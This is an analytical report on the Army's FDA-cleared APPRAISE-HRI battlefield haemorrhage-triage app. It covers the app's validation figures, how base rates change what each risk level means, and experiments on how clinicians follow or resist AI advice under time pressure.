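The FDA cleared the app through the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Army chose the Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability as the comparison, which monitors the circulation more generally. In its summary, the Army acknowledges that the two devices have different inputs and outputs and serve different patients in different settings, but argues that its own testing addressed any safety questions these differences raised. Before the formal application, the FDA sent the Army 26 questions about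 the choice of the three vital signs, the development of the model and the need for new data to validate it. Lagasse reports that in its review the agency also considered the risk that users would misinterpret the results.

MRDC slightly overstated the outcome when it announced that the FDA had concluded the app is "a useful tool" for telling who is at risk of haemorrhage. That phrase comes from the summary the Army prepared. In its letter, the FDA found the app substantially equivalent to the older device and permitted the Army to market it, but gave no opinion on how useful it is.

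### How often the levels were right

Stallings, Laxminarayan and colleagues (2023) describe in *APPRAISE-HRI* how they built the model. The team had collected readings from 2,688 trauma patients in ambulances, helicopters and an emergency department. Excluding 1,029 of them left 1,659 patients with 540 hours of usable data. Of these, 198 counted as haemorrhage cases, meaning they had a documented bleeding injury and received at least one unit of red blood cells within 24 hours of reaching hospital.

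That definition identifies people who bled and received blood, which is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for dangerous bleeding. It includes a patient who needed a single unit the next morning but excludes one who bled to death on the way to hospital before anyone could transfuse him.

The developers report likelihood ratios of 0.28 for level I, 1.00 for level II and 5.75 for level III in the development data. A likelihood ratio is how common a test result is among people with a condition, divided by how common it is among people without it. A result with a ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves the likelihood unchanged.

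A model usually does best on the data used to build it, so the later validation matters more. It used vital signs from 5,895 other patients, recorded on the way to hospital at eight sites and in the emergency department at a ninth. An independent statistician from Boston University analyzed the blinded data, according to MRDC's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025). The main test compared the first level the app gave each patient with the hospital's records of injury and transfusion. The counts and ratios below are the Army's, and the last column is calculated from them.

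| Level | Bleeding patients | Other patients | All patients | Likelihood ratio (95% confidence interval) | Share who were bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 1,372 | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.26) | 1.8% |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 3,888 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 6.6% |
| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 635 | 6.88 (6.04 to 7.84) | 41.1% |
| Total | 543 | 5,352 | 5,895 | | 9.2% |

The app put 261 of the 543 bleeding patients (48.1%) and 374 of the 5,352 other patients (7.0%) at level III. The ratio of 6.88 is the first rate divided by the second. In the table, 41.1% of patients at level III were bleeding, against 9.2% of all patients, so someone at level III is about four and a half times as likely as the average patient to be bleeding, not seven times.

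The app comfortably passed the test its backers had set. *Real Time Battlefield Casualty Care Decision Support* (Nemeth, Amos-Binks and colleagues, 2022) had published the pass marks two years before the clearance. The ratio's confidence interval had to lie below 0.60 for level I and above 2.0 for level III, and no two levels' intervals could overlap. These marks were not very demanding, since with a ratio of 2, only about 17% of the patients at level III would have been bleeding. Reifman points out that the validation results were better than the original ones. This is unusual, but the difference is small enough to be chance, because both new figures fall inside the wide confidence intervals from the development data.

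The ratios alone do not tell a medic what to do differently at each level. Level III is a strong reason to look again at a casualty, but 59% of these alarms were false, so it is a poor reason to give him the last unit of blood. Some of the 374 patients falsely flagged may have had other serious injuries, so a second look would not always be wasted. Level I is reassuring at this base rate, since about one patient in 55 was bleeding. But the app rated 25 bleeding patients low, and a medic who stopped checking on them because of it would have under-triaged them.

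Level II is more of a problem than the other two levels. The app put two thirds of all patients there, including 257 of those who were bleeding, almost as many as it put at level III. A level II result lowers the chance of bleeding only from 9.2% to 6.6%, but a tired medic could easily take the word "average" to mean "all right". If the 25 bleeding patients at level I are included, the app failed to alert the medic to 282 of the 543 bleeding patients, or 52%.

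Overall accuracy would hide this almost completely. A medic who classified level III patients as bleeding and all others as not bleeding would be right about 88.9% of patients. If he ignored the score and assumed that nobody was bleeding, he would be right about 90.8% but would miss every bleeding patient.

### The same level on a worse day

The percentages in the last column depend on the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the condition. The base rate was 9.2% in the validation but might be far higher after a blast in a confined space, and each level would then correspond to a different percentage.

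The calculation uses odds, meaning the number of people with the condition for each person without it. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. If 30% of casualties are bleeding, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Level III multiplies these odds by 6.88 to give 2.95, or a probability of 75%. Level I multiplies the original odds by 0.18, which gives a probability of about 7%.

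If the app performs as it did in the validation, and 300 of 1,000 casualties are bleeding, it will put 144 of the 300 at level III, 142 at level II and 14 at level I. Of the 700 who are not bleeding, it will put 49 at level III and 176 at level I. That makes 193 level III alarms, of which 144 are genuine.

The 30% figure is only an assumption, but it can be compared with real combat data. Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams*, analysed the records of 391 military and civilian casualties from 37 mass-casualty events. Surgical teams gave blood to 76 of them, or 19.4%. All had reached a surgical team, so the rate at the point of injury could be higher, because some people bleed to death before reaching one, or lower, because people with light injuries may never need one.

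| Chance that the casualty is bleeding | Validation study (9.2%) | Special operations surgical teams (19.4%) | Assumed (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At level I | 1.8% | 4% | 7% |
| At level II | 6.6% | 14% | 23% |
| At level III | 41% | 62% | 75% |

At a base rate of 30%, a casualty whom the app rates "low" is slightly more likely to be bleeding than a patient whom it rated "average" in the study. A medic who learned in training that level I is safe would be relying on results from American ambulances, but at this base rate one in 14 level I casualties is bleeding.

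When the base rate of serious bleeding is higher, a high-risk reading is more likely to be right and a low-risk reading is more likely to be wrong. The medic can raise the base rate himself by connecting the monitor to the casualties who worry him most. Training could teach medics rough figures for a quiet day and a bad one. An app could also let a medical officer enter an expected base rate and show a probability instead of a risk level, but a wrong entry would make every estimate wrong, and the FDA would probably want evidence on how people set the rate.

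### Why the ratios may not hold

These calculations assume that the likelihood ratios are the same in combat as in the validation. The ratios can change with the patients and their injuries, although people often treat them as fixed properties of a test.

The patients differed from soldiers. HJF, the foundation that supported the research, states that the roughly 2,000 people in the training studies were civilians. The validation sites were also American, and their patients could be as old as 90. Young, fit people can usually maintain their blood pressure for longer while losing blood, which would leave more bleeding soldiers at level I or II. A soldier who has just sprinted for cover has a fast pulse without any blood loss, which could produce more false alarms at level III. The published figures are not enough to estimate the size of either effect.

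The wounds were different too. The Army reports consistent performance across ages, sites and types of injury, except in "ruling in" haemorrhage in patients with penetrating wounds. This means the evidence that level III indicates bleeding is unreliable for people who have been shot, stabbed or hit by fragments. The Army attributes this mainly to the small number of such patients, and it may well be right, in which case a larger sample would settle the matter. But these wounds matter most in war. Of the 391 casualties Lagazzi and colleagues studied, 50% had blast injuries, 37% had penetrating injuries and 11% had a mixture. Only 10 had purely blunt injuries, such as those from falls and car crashes.

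Another difference is how long patients were monitored. The 540 hours of development data work out at just under 20 minutes per patient, and the main result of the validation concerns only the first level shown. MRDC promotes the app for situations in which a medic may hold casualties for hours and give them fluids, blood and painkillers, all of which can alter the readings. When the developers compared the levels for the same patient over time, more than 70% of the comparisons showed no change. That is fairly steady, but a medic who sees a casualty move from level II to III needs to know whether the patient is getting worse or the readings are just noisy.

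Even if the ratios held exactly, a medic could misuse them by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose he feels a weak pulse at the wrist and thinks there is an even chance that the casualty is bleeding, and the app then shows level III. Multiplying even odds by the level III ratio of 6.88 gives a probability of 87%, which is too high because the weak pulse and the low blood pressure used by the app are largely the same evidence. The app adds the most information before the medic has examined the casualty, and much less once he has already used the same signs.

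The medic learns more by combining the level with evidence that the app lacks. For example, he has seen the wounds of the casualty with fragments in his belly, and puts the chance of internal bleeding at 60%. If the phone shows level I and the validation ratio applies to this casualty, the chance falls to about 22%, which is still far too high to justify leaving him until last. The cleared use depends on the medic using the level to adjust his own judgement in this way, rather than to replace it.

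### Would a medic decide better with it?

In the Army's usability study, medics tried the app and filled in a questionnaire. They found the instructions easy to follow and a patient's risk level easy to determine, and they thought the app would help identify patients at risk of haemorrhage. The Army also reports that the medics interpreted the output correctly.

This is useful evidence that a medic won't mistake level I for the most urgent. It doesn't show that he knows how often the levels are right, because he can correctly read level III as "high risk" and still believe that the app's rating is right nine times out of ten. His liking for the app is even weaker evidence that he knows this, since the Vienna physicians trusted made-up explanations.

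Nobody has yet shown that medics make better decisions with the app than without it, or that more casualties survive. The validation compared the app with hospital records, never with a medic's own judgement of the same patients. It is unclear from the published counts whether any competent medic would have recognised most of the 261 bleeding patients at level III by their grey skin and racing pulse, in which case the app would add little, or whether medics would have missed half of them.

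An older study gives some reason for optimism. For *Automated Analysis of Vital Signs to Identify Patients with Substantial Bleeding*, Liu, Khitrov and colleagues installed an earlier version of APPRAISE on two Boston medical helicopters between 2010 and 2012, and ran it on older records from Houston. That version also used breathing rate and repeated its analysis every two minutes. It flagged 76% of the patients who went on to need nine or more units of red cells. The shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure, flagged 59% at the threshold the researchers chose. The two methods had almost the same false-alarm rate among patients who needed no blood, at 13% and 12%. The median alert came 20 minutes before the helicopter landed, which is long enough for a hospital to prepare blood and a surgical team.

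So the software did better than a sum a medic could do mentally, at least for the heaviest bleeding. The 48% figure from the later validation counts everyone who received even one unit. If the new app resembles its predecessor, it probably catches a larger share of the worst cases.

These results may not carry over to the battlefield, for two reasons. First, the analysis excluded 33 patients who died before admission, because doctors had often stopped resuscitation before they could give a large transfusion. That was sensible for a study that measured bleeding by the amount of blood given, but the excluded patients may include those a medic most needs to find. Second, the researchers hid the output from the flight crew because they had not yet validated the system and did not want it to influence care, so the study doesn't show how a crew would respond to an alert.

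Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital have begun to examine that question with a related system for hospital trauma teams, also called APPRAISE. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *APPRAISE 2.0* describes a pilot with about 20 patients and no comparison group. It tests whether the software runs reliably in real time and whether its display distracts or confuses clinicians so much that the risks exceed the benefits. It should also provide the data needed to design a later trial of whether the system works. Burns (2023) reports in *APPRAISE Study Team Seeks Feedback on New Clinical Trial for Trauma Patients* that the FDA allowed the team to include patients without their individual consent, because people with life-threatening injuries often cannot give it. CenterWatch's *APPRAISE 2.0* listed the pilot as still recruiting in May 2025. The pilot will not settle whether the phone app helps medics,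 but it is right to check for distraction first, and a medic working alone can tolerate less of it than a hospital team can.

### Designing the display with medics

In a second project, Nemeth and colleagues at Applied Research Associates and the Mayo Clinic developed the Trauma Triage Treatment and Training Decision Support system (4TDS), a phone or tablet prototype designed around the medic's work. A small wearable sensor called VitalTag sends vital signs to the phone. One display uses the same APPRAISE model to show a low, medium or high risk of internal bleeding, and others show the probability that the casualty will need a massive transfusion or go into shock. The system also includes refresher training on whether and how to do procedures that a medic may not have performed for years.

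The team interviewed 17 experienced military medics and technicians about early sketches of the screens, then tested working versions with 28 people and later with 47. The developers had aimed to predict shock up to 90 minutes ahead, but the medics told them that 30 minutes would be more than enough to begin preventive care. This matters because the model is less accurate further ahead. The chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with shock than to one without was 0.83 at the onset of shock and 0.78 at 90 minutes before, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The team had trained the shock model on intensive-care patients, who resemble battlefield casualties even less than the people in the APPRAISE studies do.

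The 47 medics rated the displays on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They gave the bleeding display 6.2 for fitting with TCCC practice and 6.1 for usefulness in gauging risk. They were less sure that it would change much for them, giving 5.4 for being better prepared to manage a haemorrhage and 5.1 for feeling more confident than with current tools.

All of them assessed the simulated casualties accurately and completed the scenario. Nemeth and colleagues take this as a success for the design, and it does suggest that the screens are clear. But because everyone passed and no group worked without 4TDS, the test cannot show whether the tool improved anyone's performance. Involving medics in the design from the start is better evidence that 4TDS fits their work than a questionnaire about a finished app would be. The evidence that it improves triage is as thin as it is for APPRAISE-HRI.

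### What two vital signs leave out

Some researchers think heart rate and blood pressure are the wrong measurements to start from. Victor Convertino of the US Army Institute of Surgical Research argues that they change very little early in a haemorrhage, because the body can still compensate for the lost blood. *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters* (Li, 2026) describes the alternative that Convertino and colleagues developed, called compensatory reserve measurement. A neural network analyses the shape of the pulse wave from a finger sensor and estimates how much capacity to compensate is left, from 100% down to 0%. The screen shows this as a coloured bar like a fuel gauge, green above 75%, amber down to 40% and red below that.

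If the measure works on the wounded, it would help with casualties whom APPRAISE-HRI is likely to miss because they are bleeding but still have near-normal readings. Convertino reports a correlation of at least 0.95 for the estimates. However, the team trained the network on healthy volunteers, using a chamber that lowers the pressure around the legs and draws blood away from the upper body. The volunteers were not wounded, in pain, frightened or cold. The APPRAISE figures look much less impressive, but they come from thousands of real trauma patients. The two sets of figures measure different things, and a direct comparison on the same casualties would be more useful than either. An Army directorate has already required the developers of a wearable trauma sensor to include the measure.

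Other algorithms keep the vital signs and add information about the wound. The Field AI Triage algorithm that Lagazzi and colleagues studied also uses the casualty's sex, the cause of injury, the visible wounds and, where available, an ultrasound scan. It predicts who will need a transfusion or certain operations. In the planned version, the medic would describe the casualty into a microphone and a language model would extract the facts, leaving the medic's hands free. This approach addresses the main gap in APPRAISE-HRI, because a visible wound, such as a hole in the belly, would count towards the score.

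The 2026 study supports it only tentatively. Lagazzi and colleagues trained the model on four fifths of the 391 casualties and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every casualty had been in a test group. That is a reasonable use of a small dataset, but it isn't the independent validation that the FDA's controls require. They also filled in missing readings with the group's median, so a casualty whose blood pressure was too low to measure could be entered with an ordinary reading. They list the small cohort, the use of vital signs from a single moment and the reliance on past records among the study's limitations.

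Civilian research suggests that this kind of prediction can remain accurate on new patients. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) describes a model that scored about 0.87 in external validation and did better than the shock index. The shock model scored 0.83 on the same scale. This kind of prediction would still need to be tested on soldiers with blast wounds.

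### Clearance without a manufacturer

The Army holds three patents on the technology, and FDA clearance let it license the app to companies that would build it into products for medics. In April 2024 MRDC was looking for such companies and reported that two had expressed interest. MRDC's *APPRAISE-HRI, an artificial intelligence enabled decision-support application for military health care providers* (2024) connects the project to a wider programme to provide all the services with medical monitors that work close to the front.

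More than two years later, there is little public sign that the app is closer to field use. In December 2025, MRDC still described adoption as a future step, and said that success would depend on medics trusting the app and understanding its limits. Reifman presented the app at a defence technology conference in 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Decision Support System Aims to Improve Battlefield Triage* describes what the app can do but mentions no unit that carries it. Neither the Army nor any company appears to have announced a licence.

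The delay harms research as well as the wounded, because until medics use the app, nobody can collect records that show how well its levels predict bleeding in combat or how medics respond to them. At the same conference, Reifman described using mathematical models to create simulated patients, because real medical datasets are often small. Simulated patients can give a model more examples to learn from, but they will bleed in the ways their designers expect.

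If combat data do arrive, using them to improve the app will take time. When the FDA clears a device, it can also approve a plan that lets the maker update the software within agreed limits. 510k Database's *K233249 APPRAISE-HRI* shows that the Army's clearance includes no such plan, and as of May 2026 it listed no further application from the same Army office. Retraining the model on soldiers with gunshot and blast wounds would therefore probably require a new submission and a new set of such patients to test it on.

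## Experiments on showing clinicians machine advice

Nobody has field records of how medics respond to a risk level on a phone, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on hospital doctors. Researchers give doctors cases along with machine advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count the doctors' mistakes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the experiment closest to battlefield triage, asked 35 clinicians from six US health systems to decide under time pressure which injured children needed a life-saving intervention. All but one of the clinicians were doctors.

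### Information alone, or information with a recommendation

The researchers compared a display that organises the facts about the patient and leaves the conclusion to the doctor with one that also gives a recommendation. Some designers prefer the first kind because they expect it to keep the doctor thinking and make blind agreement less likely, but few had tested it on experts in a hurry.

The team first surveyed 19 physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington to help design the displays. Seventeen wanted to see a recommended treatment, and 15 wanted the patient's probability of receiving it. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, although it is hard to decide how far to trust a tool without knowing roughly how often it is right. Nine physicians then commented on sketches. One objected to the label "medium risk", asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" A medic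 could object to level II on APPRAISE-HRI for the same reason.

The information display showed the patient's abnormal findings, with their number and severity, and used colour to mark changing vital signs. More information appeared as the case unfolded. The second display was identical until the end of the case, when it added a risk prediction and separate recommendations for or against blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

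Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients. For each case, a video played a spoken report from the ambulance crew and the examining clinician, averaging 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering. The researchers picked cases that their own risk models rated as borderline, so that advice could help. For transfusion, two physicians reviewed the records separately and agreed on the right answer. For neurosurgery, the researchers based the right answer on whether the patient had received it, which is a weaker standard because surgeons can operate unnecessarily or fail to operate in time.

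The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, starting from the correct answers and then making some wrong. Each participant saw three cases with no support, three with information alone and six with information and recommendations. Those six cases included 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. The researchers excluded one doctor whose videos had failed, which left 816 decisions.

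| Display | Correct decisions | Odds ratio against no support (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 55.8% | | |
| Information alone | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 0.01 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a correct decision with the display divided by the odds without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The statistical model accounted for differences between cases and between specialties, so its ratios cannot be calculated directly from the raw percentages.

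The only statistically significant gain was from information plus a recommendation, compared with no support. The difference between showing information alone and adding a recommendation was not significant (odds ratio 1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15). The trial therefore doesn't show that adding a recommendation to the information helps, though the estimate is in that direction. The 56% success rate without support understates the participants' ability because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

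### Who followed the advice

In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Accuracy also differed between the two conditions while their displays were still identical. Among final answers given while the report was still playing, 64% were correct in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% in the information-only condition. Part of that gap may arise because these figures exclude wrong answers that participants later corrected.

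After seeing a correct recommendation, participants changed 15 wrong answers to right ones. Those changes account for less than four points of the nearly nine-point gap between the recommendation display and no support. Another 29 correct answers came from participants who first answered after seeing the advice, and some of them would have been right anyway. Participants did better with the display as a whole than without it, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the recommendation.

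Wrong advice did some harm, though the study detected little of it. Participants were right in 36 of the 71 decisions where a wrong recommendation appeared (51%), compared with 132 of the 203 where a correct one appeared (65%). Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of correct versus wrong advice (p = 0.47), but their test included decisions that participants completed before seeing any advice, which would hide part of a real effect. Participants switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice only twice. They disregarded correct advice far more often, and 51 wrong answers remained after a correct recommendation appeared.

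Participants were right 64.4% of the time, but following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time. The researchers chose that 75% figure, so the result doesn't show that doctors should obey a real tool. It does show that when a tool is better than a doctor at the task, letting the doctor overrule it can lower accuracy.

Neither display measurably changed how long participants took to reach a first or final answer. Participants committed early in every condition. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs, before any examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their first answers.

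Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some of the 12 thought the advice was too crude for decisions that depend on so many factors. Others distrusted it because it could be wrong and nobody had explained how it was trained. Their distrust was reasonable, since they had no accuracy figure, although most physicians in the design survey had not asked for one.

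Participants also worried that overruling the machine could lead to lawsuits and distrust within the team. A junior surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says".

They had fewer worries about the information display, which the same surgeon thought should be "pretty objective". But the display could still mislead, because it showed the findings that the team had collected without indicating which were still missing. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that showing the gaps might prompt doctors to ask whether to wait.

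### Advice before or after the first judgement

Showing doctors the machine's advice before they have formed a view saves time, but it may anchor them, pulling their final judgement towards that advice. If they see the advice after making a provisional decision, they have to reconsider, which takes time.

Early experiments on this question used members of the public. Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), treated extra time as a remedy for anchoring. Their participants first saw a machine's prediction of a student's performance, and were more likely to move away from a wrong prediction when they had longer to think. In a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision first, and extra time made them more likely to accept the machine's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest, from the two results together, that people in a hurry stick with whichever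 opinion came first, the machine's or their own.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how each order affected accuracy and time. In their main experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules to the symptoms. The machine recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a one-minute timer for each puzzle, and others had no timer. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

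| Condition | Time per puzzle | Average score | How often people agreed with wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, no advice | 44 s | 0.51 | |
| Timer, advice first | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Timer, advice after a first answer | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |
| No timer, no advice | 86 s | 0.66 | |
| No timer, advice first | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| No timer, advice after a first answer | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |

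With the timer running, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and scored about the same, but they followed poor advice more often. Without the timer, the order made no significant difference to any of the three measures. The mass-casualty events that Rush and colleagues studied had a median of 15 casualties, so saving 14 seconds on each could save three and a half minutes in total. But an average score, like overall accuracy, does not show how dangerous the mistakes are.

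Some people were consistently more likely than others to follow poor advice. In an exploratory analysis, these people got about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The rest did well with the advice first, and worked faster. A tool could in principle detect which kind of user it has and adjust the order, though nobody has tried this with medics. In an earlier round of the experiment, people who had worked with the timer kept their hurried habits after the researchers removed it. Medics who learn a triage app only in timed drills might do the same.

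Results from people solving puzzles about aliens may not apply to doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with help from a customised version of GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed. The system compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first.

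The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, and that difference was statistically significant. They also took 631 seconds per case instead of 688, but this difference was significant only when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

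How the system presented its advice may have mattered as much as the order. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, doctors did not benefit significantly from an ordinary version of the model. Everett and colleagues credit their redesign for the improvement, though their participants also had more experience with such tools.

Showing the system's advice first did no harm in this trial because the system scored close to 90% on its own, so doctors who shifted towards its opinion usually ended up with the right answer. Seeing advice first does seem to influence doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred noticeably more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

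The best order therefore depends on whether the tool or the medic is more likely to be right about the casualty. APPRAISE-HRI failed to flag about half of the bleeding patients in its validation, so a medic who first sees a risk level of "average" could accept it too early for a man with a belly wound. A medic using that app should look at the wound before the phone, and usually will, because the app can take ten minutes to produce a risk level. If a future tool clearly outperforms medics at a particular judgement, showing its advice first would make more sense.

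A clinician's opinion can also bias a machine's output. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to produce an independent assessment even when the doctor had already answered. In a sample of those cases, its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the system answered first. This matters for triage tools that take spoken descriptions, like the planned version of the Field AI Triage algorithm. A medic who dictates to a language model should describe what he finds and leave out his guess at the category. Otherwise the model may repeat his guess, and he may take that as confirmation.

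### When wrong advice replaces a right answer

One way to measure automation bias is to count how often people give up a right answer after seeing a machine's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a kind of DNA test. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

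The 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and this kind of mistake could not happen, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some of these experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

Under a time limit, experts relied more on the AI's figure, which made such mistakes larger but not more frequent. Experts relied on it less if they had more years of practice or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This is mildly worrying for triage, where the person using the device may have only months of medical training.

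Training people to question AI seems an obvious way to reduce overreliance on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors with such training, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

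Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three cases with planted errors was about 28 points.

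The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from being misled, but it may still have helped them, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. Other evidence suggests that this can happen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice greatly improved it.

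The size of the harm remains uncertain. Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found good evidence that AI helps with narrow detection tasks such as reading mammograms. The evidence of harm, including the Qazi trial, came from single studies or from designs with weaknesses. Another of these studies is relevant to medics, who may lose AI help if their batteries die. After doctors had used AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of unaided examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall.

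### When the outcomes contradict the machine

A doctor who receives one piece of bad advice may have no way of knowing it is bad. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would stop believing a machine once they could see that it was wrong. They recruited 105 doctors online and showed each of them 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

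The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. These doctors still rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the right answer was zero.

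The more often doctors followed a label, the less likely they were to discover that it was wrong. A doctor who treats 89% of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive sees only about three go untreated, which is too few to show what would have happened without the drug.

A medic would struggle to notice from his own experience that a triage tool is failing, because his patients leave on a helicopter and he may never hear what became of them. The outcomes he does hear about can mislead him. If he treats the casualties with the highest scores first and they live, their survival seems to confirm the scores, whether or not they needed to go first. An army that relies on medics to notice a failing tool will probably find out late, so someone who can compare the records of many casualties has to check it.

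Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was artificial. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Deferring to the labels may therefore have been sensible at first. It is harder to justify in the final ratings, which the doctors could have based on the recoveries they had just watched. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how much more often they treated the patients labelled highly sensitive. Asking medics whether they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

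### Automation bias or ordinary false information

Zwaan and colleagues argue that the first trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the ordinary effect of false information, which would mislead doctors whoever supplied it, rather than a bias towards machines. The trial can't rule this out because no group received the same errors from a human colleague.

Two other findings support their objection. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their task with members of the public, without describing the labels as AI-generated, and those participants followed the false labels in much the same way. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians thought less of advice when they were told it came from an AI, the opposite of what we would expect if they trusted machines blindly. Neither finding is conclusive, because the first relies on comparing different groups of people and the second concerns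 clinicians' opinions of the advice rather than their decisions.

The two explanations suggest different remedies, even though the harm to the casualty is the same. If people have a special deference to machines, warning them that the AI makes mistakes and teaching them its weaknesses should help. If people are prone to believe what they are told, whatever the source, those measures will achieve less, and designers should focus on making errors rarer and easier to see. In the example of the slipped sensor, the display should show that the pulse reading is two minutes old. This would help under either explanation, so it should come before any attempt to change the medic's attitude to AI.

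Even if medics believe machines and colleagues equally, a machine's errors reach more people. A fault in a triage app misleads every medic who carries it, in the same direction and possibly on the same day, whereas a sergeant who misjudges a wound misleads only the people within earshot.

In 2026 Qazi and colleagues followed their first trial with a trial of nudges against automation bias. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to decide. A worthwhile nudge for a triage tool has to reduce agreement with wrong advice by more than it reduces agreement with right advice, and a trial should report both figures. Earlier studies found that withholding advice until people had committed to an answer can reduce their acceptance of good and bad advice alike. In the trauma experiment, doctors already left 51 wrong answers unchanged after seeing correct advice, so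 more suspicion could easily have made the results worse.

### From a hospital screen to a casualty

These experiments tested clinicians or members of the public at computer screens, not medics under fire. Participants could give each case their full attention, and their mistakes hurt nobody. Even the trauma experiment allowed about two minutes per patient, whereas a responder using the British rule spends ten seconds. It also gave participants the examination findings in a clear voice, whereas a medic has to find them by hand. Its participants judged one patient at a time, so they never had to divert blood from one child to another.

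Combat could make a medic more likely to defer to machine advice or more likely to ignore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is hard to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. Both findings apply to a medic who is busy dressing a wound. But a medic who has already decided may stick to his first answer, as Cao's participants did under time pressure, and the advice would then be useless rather than dangerous. Which happens probably depends on whether he sees the screen or the casualty first.

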